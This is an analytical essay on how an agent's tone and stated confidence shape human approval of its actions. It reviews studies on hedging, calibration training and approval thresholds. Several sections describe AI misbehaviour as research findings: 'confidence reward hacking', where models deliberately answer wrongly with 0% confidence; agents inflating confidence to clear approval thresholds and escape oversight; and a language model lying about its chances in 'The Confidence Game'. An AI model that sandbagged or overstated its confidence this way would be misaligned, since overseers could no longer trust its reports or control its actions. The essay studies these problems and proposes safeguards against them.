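Telling people how sure a system is can change which answers they accept without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that people accepted recommendations more often when the system displayed high confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because the cases that were hard for the system were also hard for them. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that stated confidence affected whether people thought a system was right, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they followed it.

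Kim and colleagues (2024) compared confident answers with hedged ones that used phrases such as "I'm not sure". The hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to accept its answers. Lower acceptance is useful only if the additional answers people reject are mostly wrong. Poelitz and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes lower acceptance of wrong answers from a general drop in acceptance.

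The study used recorded exchanges from a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece, and an AI model picks one and places it on a board that the person can't see. The 210 participants read these exchanges up to one of the AI's moves, then chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a clearer instruction. Only 36% of the AI's moves were correct. Each participant saw one of five versions.

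| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges helped a lot when the researchers placed them, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged about half of those and none of the right ones. Compared with the exact description alone, acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 points and acceptance of right moves fell by about 5.

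A real assistant has to place its hedges without being told which of its answers are wrong. When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 29 of the 42 hedged moves (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, the hedges were placed almost at random. People then accepted fewer right moves as well as fewer wrong ones. Acceptance of right moves that carried a hedge fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of wrong moves without a hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the missing hedge as a good sign.

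Hedges reduce reliance on wrong answers only when the assistant can tell, at least roughly, which answers are wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents can barely distinguish their successes from their failures, so they would probably hedge on right and wrong actions alike.

Hedges that mostly delay correct actions can still be worthwhile when mistakes are expensive. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and users respond at the rates in the table. Adding the model's own hedges to an exact description would lead users to delay about 7 more wrong deletions and about 167 more right ones. If each needless delay costs $1, the hedges save money overall once a wrong deletion costs more than about $24. The experiment was too small to estimate these rates precisely, but the calculation shows why the same hedge could be worthwhile for customer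 records but not for scratch files.

The exact description produced the most practical result here. The AI seemed equally confident with or without it, at about 86 out of 100, but with it people accepted 21 points fewer wrong moves and just as many right ones. It let them compare the piece they had asked for with the piece the AI had placed. An agent could be just as exact by writing "I'm about to delete *billing_test*, which has 40,000 rows and a login from last night" in whatever tone its developer prefers.

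### Longer answers

Upbeat messages also tend to be longer, and length may affect trust by itself. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which wordier explanations raised trust. The newer experiments on manner mostly can't separate its effect from that of length. The energetic assistant that Abukar and colleagues tested wrote 146 words per reply on average, compared with 115 for the neutral one and 90 for the careful one. Its lead on holiday planning may have come from its energy or from the extra suggestions in its longer replies.

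In the flood experiment, tailoring added about 21 words to each answer. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, warmth alone and tailoring alone no longer had significant effects on persuasion, but their combined effect remained. They note that this adjustment isn't conclusive, because the changes in style caused the changes in length and readability.

Poelitz and colleagues controlled length more tightly. Their three versions with an exact description differed by only about two words on average, so length can't explain the effect of the hedges. The description itself added about five words and made people accept fewer wrong moves, so extra length doesn't have to make people less critical. The effect of added words depends on whether they give the reader something to check, which "Let's get this place sparkling!" doesn't.

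### Looking for errors

Confident wording seems to make people read less critically. Park and colleagues planted flaws in explanations and gave each explanation hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), neutral wording ("likely", "suggests") or confident wording ("definitely", "without doubt"). Confident wording lowered the odds that a participant reported an error to about 0.6 times the odds with neutral wording. Someone with a 50% chance of reporting an error with neutral wording would have about a 38% chance with confident wording. Participants' agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed.

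This pattern would worry someone designing an approval request, because a survey of satisfied users wouldn't reveal it. But people also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, and the estimate for confident wording covers sound and flawed explanations together. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, including imaginary ones. The participants also had nothing to look up. They were judging whether the reasoning was sound, which is only part of checking an agent's claim about a database.

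The quiz is more useful here because a browser extension logged every page people opened, so Yazan and colleagues didn't have to rely on what participants remembered or admitted. The next table compares the odds of each kind of check with the warm chatbot and with the neutral one. A figure of 1 would mean no difference, and the ranges are calculated from the standard errors that the researchers report.

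| Kind of check | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the chatbot a message | 0.5 | 0.1 to 2.5 |
| Opening another AI source | 1.3 | 0.3 to 5.8 |
| Opening an ordinary website | 0.6 | 0.1 to 3.1 |

None of these differences is significant, and the ranges include both large falls and large rises, so the experiment leaves open whether warmth changes how often people check. The ranges are wide because people's habits varied so much. On ordinary websites, 82 participants checked all six answers and 63 checked none. Participants who generally trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources, and this trust mattered far more than the chatbot's manner.

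Checking also didn't guarantee a right answer. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate, but people who opened a larger number of ordinary websites were not. Published sources disagree on the questions used, so a quick search could turn up the same mistake the chatbot had made. An agent's user can often check more reliably, for example by using a login record to settle whether a database is in use.

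Yazan and colleagues think warmth influences people after they have checked. Someone who finds that the chatbot and a website disagree still has to choose between them, and a friendly manner may make them more likely to choose the chatbot. This would explain why agreement changed without any clear change in checking. It would also mean that requiring users to open the database before approving a deletion wouldn't fully protect them if what they found there was ambiguous.

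The way an assistant presents its uncertainty can reduce checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions, compared several uncertainty displays. When the display showed uncertainty for each relationship that an answer asserted, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, although they agreed with the AI no more than before. They may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Showing uncertainty for each token increased agreement. Measuring only agreement would therefore have made the first display seem harmless.

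### People supervising agents

Studies of people supervising agents have varied the agent's work and how the screen presents it, but not the agent's tone. They still show how much users miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks and failed a visible test in another third. In the rest, it passed the visible tests but broke one of the requirements. The instructions had warned participants that the visible tests covered only basic functions.

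Participants missed 43 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More experienced programmers caught more defects, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a failed test, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If one smooth task is enough to make users less careful, an agent's cheerful tone may reduce their checking only a little further.

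*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a browser while its user watches. The paper covers three studies with 12 people each. In one session, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. The participant could have looked at the cart but believed the log entry, which was worded as an ordinary statement of fact.

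Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their overall accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A tidy, confident account of the work may therefore reassure people more than exclamation marks do.

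Tone could also matter before an agent first asks for approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and review its plan. A developer who finds the plan convincing may give the agent wider permissions. The agent then sends fewer approval requests, so the wording of its later messages matters less.

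### From answering questions to approving actions

An approval request usually depends on a factual claim, such as "this is the disposable copy". To that extent it resembles a quiz answer, so people will probably accept a wrong claim more readily when it is expressed with warmth or certainty. The puzzle experiment adds a little support, because its participants judged an AI's moves and could undo them or ask for an explanation. But they were rating recordings, and nothing happened if they chose badly.

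Other parts of the decision have no counterpart in a quiz. Someone approving a deletion has to judge whether the user who gave the instruction meant it to cover this database, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether a backup exists. They could correctly agree that the database has "test" in its name and still be wrong to allow the deletion. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions, whose effects may never appear in the code. It notes that little is known about whether developers who are careful with one are careful with the other. If that is uncertain for the same person and the same agent, results from people answering trivia questions can only be a rough guide to how people approve an agent's actions.

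The stakes in these experiments were also low, so the results could overstate or understate how much tone matters when stakes are high. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their main study, people said they put more effort into checking when a task was important. Tone might therefore have less effect when $50,000 is at risk, but only if the user knows about the risk, and a breezy message might keep them from noticing it. None of the experiments on warmth or confident wording tested whether tone changes how serious people think an action is.

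Real agents are also right more often than the assistants in these experiments. The quiz chatbot was wrong half the time and the puzzle AI nearly two-thirds of the time, so attentive participants had reason to become suspicious. A user whose agent has been right 200 times in a row has little reason for suspicion and may have grown used to clicking "allow". Tone might matter less for that user because they no longer read the message, or it might matter more because nothing else prompts them to stop.

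The coding experiment could test this with few changes. Its agent would write upbeat, plain or sober messages, and would sometimes ask to run a command, occasionally a destructive one. Researchers would need many more participants, though. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people caught 39% of the silent defects. An 80% chance of detecting a fall to 29% would require about 350 defective tasks for each tone, and that study had 71 in total.

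## Can confidence stay honest when it earns the agent more freedom

Since users miss many of an agent's mistakes, a developer might train the agent to estimate its chance of success accurately and let it act alone whenever the estimate is high enough. The training can work, because some scoring methods give honest estimates the best score on average. But once a high estimate also lets the agent act without asking, the agent may gain more from that freedom by exaggerating than it loses in score.

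### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, an agent gets its best average score by stating its true estimate. One such rule is the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose the agent's information makes it 70% likely that a database is a disposable copy. If the agent says 70%, its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 when the database is disposable and 0.7² = 0.49 when it isn't, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 95%, the penalties are 0.0025 and 0.9025, and the average rises to 0.27. If it says 50%, the penalty is 0.25 either way.

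In general, for an agent that has an estimate p and reports r,

average penalty = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term depends on how uncertain the agent is, and reporting a different number doesn't change it. The second is zero only when r = p. Neither depends on the cost of a mistake, so an agent that is 70% sure does best to say 70% whether $20 or $50,000 is at stake.

Some scoring rules that look just as sensible reward dishonesty. Suppose the penalty were the plain difference between stated confidence and outcome, instead of its square. An agent that is right 70% of the time would then average a penalty of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so training would teach it to claim certainty.

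In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used another proper rule, based on logarithms. A model that stated confidence r received log r when its answer was right and log(1 − r) when it was wrong. This rule penalises confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. When an agent is wrong, raising its stated confidence from 95% to 99% increases its Brier penalty from 0.90 to 0.98, but its logarithmic penalty from 3.0 to 4.6. Training with this reward substantially improved the calibration of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, including on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on.

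### Scoring every step by how the task ends

Agents are harder to score than models that answer questions, because many routes can lead to the same goal and a single step often has no right answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, published in October 2026, avoids this problem by scoring predictions about the whole task. With each action, the agent states the probability that the task will succeed, and training scores each estimate against the final outcome. If an agent says 30%, 50% and 80% at three successive steps and then fails, its Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.64.

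The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Training ran for 120 rounds, each with six attempts at each of four tasks. Every step earned a reward for the attempt's success and another for accurate confidence, both measured against the average for the six attempts. A control version earned rewards for success and for writing its confidence in the right format, but not for accurate confidence.

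| | Untrained | Control | Trained on outcomes (four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19% | 19% to 20% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.115 |
| Discrimination (AUROC), first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Success among the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 47% | 56% to 66% |

The agent could have reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 just by lowering its confidence at every step. Failed attempts ran longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to an attempt that succeeded. An agent that said 6% at every step would have had almost no calibration error, and training lowered the agent's average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The gain in discrimination is smaller, but it is better evidence that the agent learned something about individual tasks.

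The agent mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it. Before training, it gave exactly 50% confidence at the first step of every task in one test. After training, its confidence at the first step already helped predict which tasks it would complete and which it would fail. But across attempts at the same task, its confidence was no better a guide to success than before. In TextWorld, a second set of text games, it became a better guide, though only in the first few steps. Live tests in WebShop, a simulated online shop, were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded.

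A number like this could help a user decide which jobs to give an agent. It is less suited to stopping a particular deletion, because it estimates how likely the task is to succeed, and a task can succeed even if one of its steps destroys something. If the simulation's test of success ignores lost files, an agent that expects to finish the job by deleting them should report high confidence.

Models may also fail to learn from a proper score because they rarely try low numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, whether or not the answers were right. Training can reinforce an answer of 30% only if the model sometimes gives it. Training one of the models with a reward for right answers and a Brier penalty reduced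 its calibration error, but its confidence didn't become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model had mostly replaced some high numbers with other high numbers. On a harder set of maths problems its accuracy was 39% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

To fix this, they trained the model on a wide range of confidence scores before the reward training began. They sampled 50 answers to each practice question and gave each answer a target halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which was 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, each right answer got a target of 80% and each wrong one got 30%. Models that started from this training ended up better calibrated, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, under all five reward methods the researchers tried.

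### Failing on purpose

The term p(1 − p) in the average penalty is zero both when the agent is certain to succeed and when it is certain to fail. An agent that can choose its answer can therefore get a perfect score by answering wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows it in small models, which almost entirely stopped giving right answers when trained on the Brier score alone.

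Rewarding right answers as well can fix this, but only if the reward is large enough relative to the Brier penalty. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and the penalty has weight k. A model with probability p of being right scores p − kp(1 − p) on average if it tries its best and reports its confidence honestly, and 0 if it gives up and reports 0% confidence. On a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right, trying scores an average of 0.09 if k is 1 but −0.12 if k is 2. When k is 2, giving up scores higher on every question where the model's chance is below 50%, whereas it never scores higher when k is 1 or less.

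The results for one small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, broadly follow this arithmetic. The questions were about a set of documents, but the researchers had removed two at random, so some questions were hard to answer from the rest.

| Reward | Right answers, easy | Right answers, medium | Right answers, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
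| Right answers and Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With k = 2, the model gave up mostly on the harder questions, where giving up earns more reward on average. The same reward did almost no harm on one set of maths problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a developer who tested it on only one set could easily miss the problem.

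A calibration test wouldn't catch an agent that predicts failure and then leaves the job undone. Such an agent is like a model that replies "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated and may look modest. The problem shows up only if someone also counts the jobs the agent completes. The whole-task method gave success and accurate confidence equal weight, and its agents still completed about 20% of tasks, as one would expect from this analysis.

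Bani-Harouni and colleagues closed the loophole differently. Their model answered first, and training then treated the answer as fixed and adjusted only the confidence. An agent could likewise commit to an action before rating its confidence in it. But this offers less protection in a long task, because an agent that has predicted failure still chooses the steps that follow.

### When a high number also earns permission

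Both fixes assume that the agent gains nothing from its stated confidence except a score for accuracy. Any other reward that depends on stated confidence can change which number earns the highest total reward. For example, one version of the whole-task method added a small bonus for staying away from 0% and 100%. Its formula implies that an agent with a 20% chance of success would score best by saying 29%.

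A reward for being allowed to act does more damage, because it pushes the number up just where the user needs it to be low. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, published in May, analyse an agent with both rewards. Leaving out the part that its report can't affect, its payoff is

−w_C(r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R,

where w_C is the weight on accurate confidence, w_A is the weight on being allowed to act, q(r) is the chance that a report of r wins approval, and R is the reward for doing the task.

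Suppose approval is linear, so that a report of 70% wins approval 70% of the time, and the task reward is 1. The payoff is then −w_C(r − p)² + w_A r. It is highest where its slope is zero:

−2w_C(r − p) + w_A = 0, so r = p + w_A/(2w_C).

The agent adds the same amount to every estimate but never reports more than 100%. If w_C is 1 and w_A is 0.04, it adds 2 percentage points, so it reports an estimate of 70% as 72%. If w_A is 0.4, it adds 20 points and reports 90%.

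A user who knew the weights could subtract the exaggeration from the agent's reported confidence. Otherwise, the user would have to estimate it by comparing reports with results, and halving the exaggeration quadruples the number of cases needed. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 150 cases are enough to detect a 20-point exaggeration with a 5% risk of error either way, but a 2-point exaggeration takes about 15,000.

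Real approval rules more often have a cut-off. Suppose the agent may act alone only if it reports at least t. If its estimate p is below t, an honest report earns nothing from acting. Raising the report to exactly t costs w_C(t − p)² in accuracy and gains w_A R. The agent therefore does best to overstate whenever

w_C(t − p)² < w_A R.

With w_C = 1, w_A = 0.04, R = 1 and t = 0.95, this holds for every p above 0.75.

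| Agent's estimate | Accuracy cost of saying 95% | Gain from acting | Report that pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1225 | 0.04 | 60% |
| 74% | 0.0441 | 0.04 | 74% |
| 76% | 0.0361 | 0.04 | 95% |
| 90% | 0.0025 | 0.04 | 95% |
| 97% | None, since 97% already passes | 0.04 | 97% |

The user sees "95%" before actions whose real chance of being right may be anywhere from just above 75% to 95%. If these chances are spread evenly over that range, 15% of the actions will be wrong instead of 5%.

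A model could learn to say "95%" in these cases without scheming or ever reasoning about approval, because reward training makes whatever scores well more likely. The accuracy score still limits how far the agent will exaggerate. Without it, nothing in the payoff would stop the agent from saying "100%" every time.

### Why a stricter threshold doesn't solve it

A user who knew the weights could also compensate for exaggeration by setting a higher threshold. In the example, a threshold of 95% allows exactly the actions with at least a 75% chance of being right. In general, the threshold has to be √(w_A R/w_C) above the standard the user wants to enforce, which is 20 points here. Since the agent can't report more than 100% confidence, no threshold can enforce a standard above 80% with these weights.

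High-stakes actions need much stricter standards. To enforce a 99.99% standard, the reward for acting would have to be at most a hundred-millionth of the weight on accurate confidence.

The formula also suggests a problem with raising the threshold as the stakes rise, although this is an inference from the formula and not a result in the paper. If the user raises the threshold from 95% to 99% and the weights stay the same, the range in which the agent overstates its confidence moves from 75–95% to 79–99%. The range is still 20 points wide, but each mistake costs more at higher stakes. If a mistake costs $20 and the agent's real chance of success is just above 75%, the expected loss is about $5, but its report of 95% implies $1. If a mistake costs $50,000 and the real chance is just above 79%, the expected loss is about $10,500, but a report of 99% implies $500. The range also gets wider if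 important tasks earn the agent a larger reward.

Giving accurate confidence more weight narrows the range slowly, and cutting it from 20 points to 2 takes a hundredfold increase. Confidence reward hacking also limits that weight, since the penalty's weight shouldn't exceed the reward for a right answer. A developer can raise the penalty's weight and the reward together if the agent earns the reward for being right whether or not it is allowed to act. But if the agent must act to earn that reward, and both weights are 1, it does best to claim 95% whenever its real chance of being right is above about 35%.

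### How serious the trilemma is

The trilemma is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, always report its confidence honestly and always act alone if its confidence in some of the most useful actions falls below the approval threshold. It can do any two of these, so it has to ask permission when it is unsure, exaggerate its confidence, or pick easier actions that it can honestly call safe.

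The theorem is less alarming than its name, because most users want an agent that sometimes has to ask. The more important result is that training pushes the agent to ask less and exaggerate its confidence.

The theorem also defines calibration strictly, requiring each report to match the agent's chance of success in that case. Ordinary tests check only averages, so an agent that is right 96% of the time overall could pass by reporting 96% for every action. It would also clear a 95% threshold every time, even for actions it had good reason to doubt.

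Even with a sharp cut-off, an agent would probably learn to exaggerate its confidence. The model may be too pessimistic here, because an agent that moves from 80% to 85% loses accuracy and still has to ask. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that training that proceeds by small improvements might therefore never discover the benefit of stating 95%. But the experiments on confidence training found that models already state high numbers most of the time, so they would probably try 95% often enough to discover that it lets them act without asking.

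The paper's experiment shows which answers such a payoff favours, but not what a model learns from it. The researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B answer 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and programming up to 32 times each, then used a formula to pick the answer with the highest payoff. They measured confidence from the model's word probabilities because its stated confidence was useless. In an earlier run, the model had stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers.

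With no reward for clearing the confidence threshold, using a formula to pick the best of 32 answers halved the Brier penalty. With the largest reward, the penalty was 41% higher than with no reward. When the threshold was 70%, 66% of the answers selected on questions the model usually got wrong had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the formula had only one answer to choose from. Two other small models showed the same pattern. However, the formula was given which answers were right, and nobody trained the models on the payoff, so whether training would produce this much exaggeration is untested.

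### The Confidence Game

In the trilemma, a scoring rule restrains the agent. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, October 2026) asks whether the agent's reputation could restrain it instead. In its game, a user faces a series of tasks and can either do each one, which takes effort but always works, or delegate it to an agent for a fee that is less of a burden than the effort. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports "high" or "low". It earns the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and sees its results only on the tasks it is given.

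In the two-round version, honesty is not an equilibrium, because an agent expected to be honest could gain by lying. Suppose the user believes that agents always tell the truth. If an agent reports "high" and then fails, the user assumes it had a good chance and was unlucky. An agent with a poor chance can therefore report "high", collect the fee and lose none of the user's trust.

Reputation restrains the agent only if a failure would lose it the next job and it cares enough about that job. An agent whose reputation can survive a failure lies about every hard task, however much it values future work. Even when reputation does restrain the agent, it still lies some of the time, because if it never lied, the user would blame every failure on bad luck and it could lie without hurting its reputation. It also lies more often the more the user trusts it, which is a concern for anyone who plans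 to relax supervision as an agent builds up a good record.

The researchers then had a language model play the agent. They gave it the true chance of success on each task, so poor self-knowledge couldn't explain any gap between that chance and the confidence it reported. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances on the others.

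The experiment replaced the human user with a formula that updated beliefs by the rules of probability, so it shows how a model behaves towards an ideal user, but not whether the model could fool a real one. The fee also gave the model an explicit reason to lie, which most agents in use don't have, though training that rewards completed tasks could create a similar one.

The model lied less than the theory predicts. When the best strategy was to lie about every hard task, it lied roughly 72% of the time. It nearly always chose the report that it said it expected to earn more from, so it lied less because it underestimated the user's trust, not because it was reluctant to lie. It estimated a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a "high" report, but the user always did. A model that predicted its user's behavior more accurately might therefore lie more.

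The effect carried over to real multiple-choice maths questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy 73%. Playing the game doubled that gap, from 9.6 to 19.2 points. The game also made its stated confidence less informative. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. Accuracy on answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more fell from 87% to 74%.

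Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much value a user would lose to the model's lies in the two-round game. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of the value an honest agent would have provided. Even a user who knew exactly how often the agent lied, and discounted its reports accordingly, would recover less than a third of that loss, because "high" no longer separates the good tasks from the bad.

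### Relying on track record

One remedy is to base an agent's freedom on its results rather than on what it says about itself. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a version for organisations that act on AI recommendations. The organisation acts on a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a process it has already tested. The AI's weight depends mainly on its validated reliability and the risk involved, and very little on its stated confidence. In simulations, this method did better than five simpler policies, except when the AI was persistently poor, where one of the simpler policies did better. Dixon tested it only on synthetic cases and a replay of historical markets. The method suits decisions that can be carried out in part, such as investing a share of a fund, but not all-or-nothing actions, such as deleting a database.

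Agents also build track records slowly on irreversible actions, where those records matter most. About 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, so an agent that has taken 10,000 actions might have taken 80 irreversible ones. Even if all 80 went well, its true error rate on such actions could still be nearly 4%. Its thousands of successes on reversible actions are little evidence of how it would treat a customer database, though a user might well trust it because of them.

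A track record can also mislead because the user sees results only for the actions they allow. Developers can partly fix this by running the agent in a simulation, where they can let blocked actions, such as deletions, go ahead and see which would have been mistakes.

### Having a separate assessor

Another remedy is to let one model choose the action and another estimate its chance of success. Training rewards the assessor only for accuracy, so its w_A is zero and honest estimates again earn the highest reward. Lovén and colleagues prove that this removes the reason to exaggerate if the assessor knows everything the agent knows.

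In practice, assessors often lack the knowledge they need. When Kaddour and colleagues had second copies of coding models review finished patches, the copies were far too optimistic. Separating the roles of agent and assessor removes an incentive to mislead, but it can't supply knowledge that neither model has.

Small errors in the assessor's ratings can change which actions it approves, even when they barely affect its score. An assessor that is always 5 points too high adds only 0.0025 to its average Brier penalty, which a tester might dismiss. But it would rate a deletion with a 91% chance of being right at 96%, and so approve it at a 95% threshold. Developers therefore need to test the assessor on cases near the threshold, where its errors change the decision.

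The assessor also has to stay free of the agent's incentives. If a developer keeps the assessors whose users complain least about interruptions, it will favor those that approve more actions, and its choice of assessor will again reward acting.

### Fixing the rules in advance

The third remedy is to decide before the work starts which actions the agent may take alone. In Lovén and colleagues' version, the agent acts alone only if the action is on an approved list and the agent's honest confidence clears the threshold. It hands everything else to someone competent. Their proof assumes that some mechanism forces the agent to follow these rules and report honestly. Announcing the rules isn't enough, because the agent would still gain by overstating its confidence to clear the threshold.

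A rule that ignores stated confidence needs less enforcement. Lovén and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule stays proper only if any reward added to it doesn't vary with the report. So if software decides which deletions need approval by looking at the command, the target and the backups, the agent gains no freedom by claiming 95% confidence. It can still tell the user how confident it is, and scoring can still reward it for reporting honestly. Leaving confidence out of the decision loses little, because agents' confidence is currently a poor guide to which actions will fail. The drawback is that users get more questions about actions the agent had good reason to be sure of.

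Earlier work on forecasting suggests a way to keep using the agent's confidence number. If the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, and the scoring corrects for how likely each choice was, honest forecasts can score best even when they affect the decision. But Lovén and colleagues point out that this fails when the forecaster has its own stake in the outcome, as an agent rewarded for acting does. Random approval would also be unacceptable for actions such as deleting a live database.

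For destructive actions, rules fixed in advance are the most promising of the three, because they don't depend on a long record or a well-informed assessor. But they don't completely remove the incentive to exaggerate. When a rule sends a deletion to the user for approval, the user sees the agent's stated confidence before deciding, and people accept recommendations more often when a system displays high confidence. If the developer later trains the agent on which requests users approved, the training will reward exaggeration, even though the rule itself doesn't use the agent's confidence. To prevent this, the developer would have to leave users' approvals out of the reward or hide the agent's confidence until the user has decided.

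## Deciding when to pause and what to say

Anyone writing an agent's rules in advance has to decide which actions need approval and what an approval request should contain. Some large developers have published such rules, and researchers have tested several ways for an agent to choose when to stop. It is fairly easy to make agents stop more often, but harder to make them stop before the right actions.

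### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Its October 2025 edition gives "clean up my desktop" as an example of a request that an assistant might misunderstand and answer by deleting all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To prevent such surprises, the agent and the user must share an understanding of the scope of the work, including which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must pause for approval. Within that scope, the agent should avoid irreversible effects where it can, and prefer actions it can undo itself to ones the user would have to undo. The Model Spec suggests taking precautions, such as a backup or a dry run, before an irreversible step.

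OpenAI illustrated these rules with an example in which a user wants old promotional emails deleted. In the bad response, the agent begins "Sure! I'll go through your email" and starts deleting. In the good response, the agent warns that deletions could be hard to undo and offers to archive the emails instead. The responses also differ in tone, but the fault OpenAI names is that the agent acted without considering side effects, so a cheerful agent that offered to archive the emails would have followed the rules.

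OpenAI has linked expressed uncertainty to the stakes more directly. In the February 2025 edition, it told models to consider how much harm a wrong answer could do, and to explain their doubts more fully when a single wrong detail could have real consequences. This is consistent with the decision theory, because the stakes change the explanation but not the estimate.

A new edition replaced these rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and be truthful about their uncertainty. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs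 Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences, but models should still make errors and risks visible. A user can therefore ask for a bubbly agent, but it should still mention that the billing system logged in to the test database last night, because the database may be in real use.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the old and new editions similar in philosophy and practice. He also complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A deletion that is 97% likely to be harmless is one such case.

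In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Anthropic suggests that Claude keep working on something else or make its choices easy to reverse. It also wants Claude to be open about how confident it is, and says that a good professional adapts their emotional expression to the context. A sober message before a deletion would fit this guidance but isn't required.

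Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page document focuses on human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under that rule, an agent that needed approval for a deletion and didn't get it would leave the database alone.

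None of these rules calls for a model to sound less cheerful as the risk rises. They also describe what the companies want, which can differ from what their models do. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Microsoft hadn't yet used its draft in training at the time of publication.

### Grading actions by whether anyone can undo them

Developers can enforce such rules with software that grades each tool call before it runs. The software checks the command, its target and the available backups to determine whether the agent may go ahead. The next table shows one possible scheme, based on OpenAI's preference for actions the agent can undo itself.

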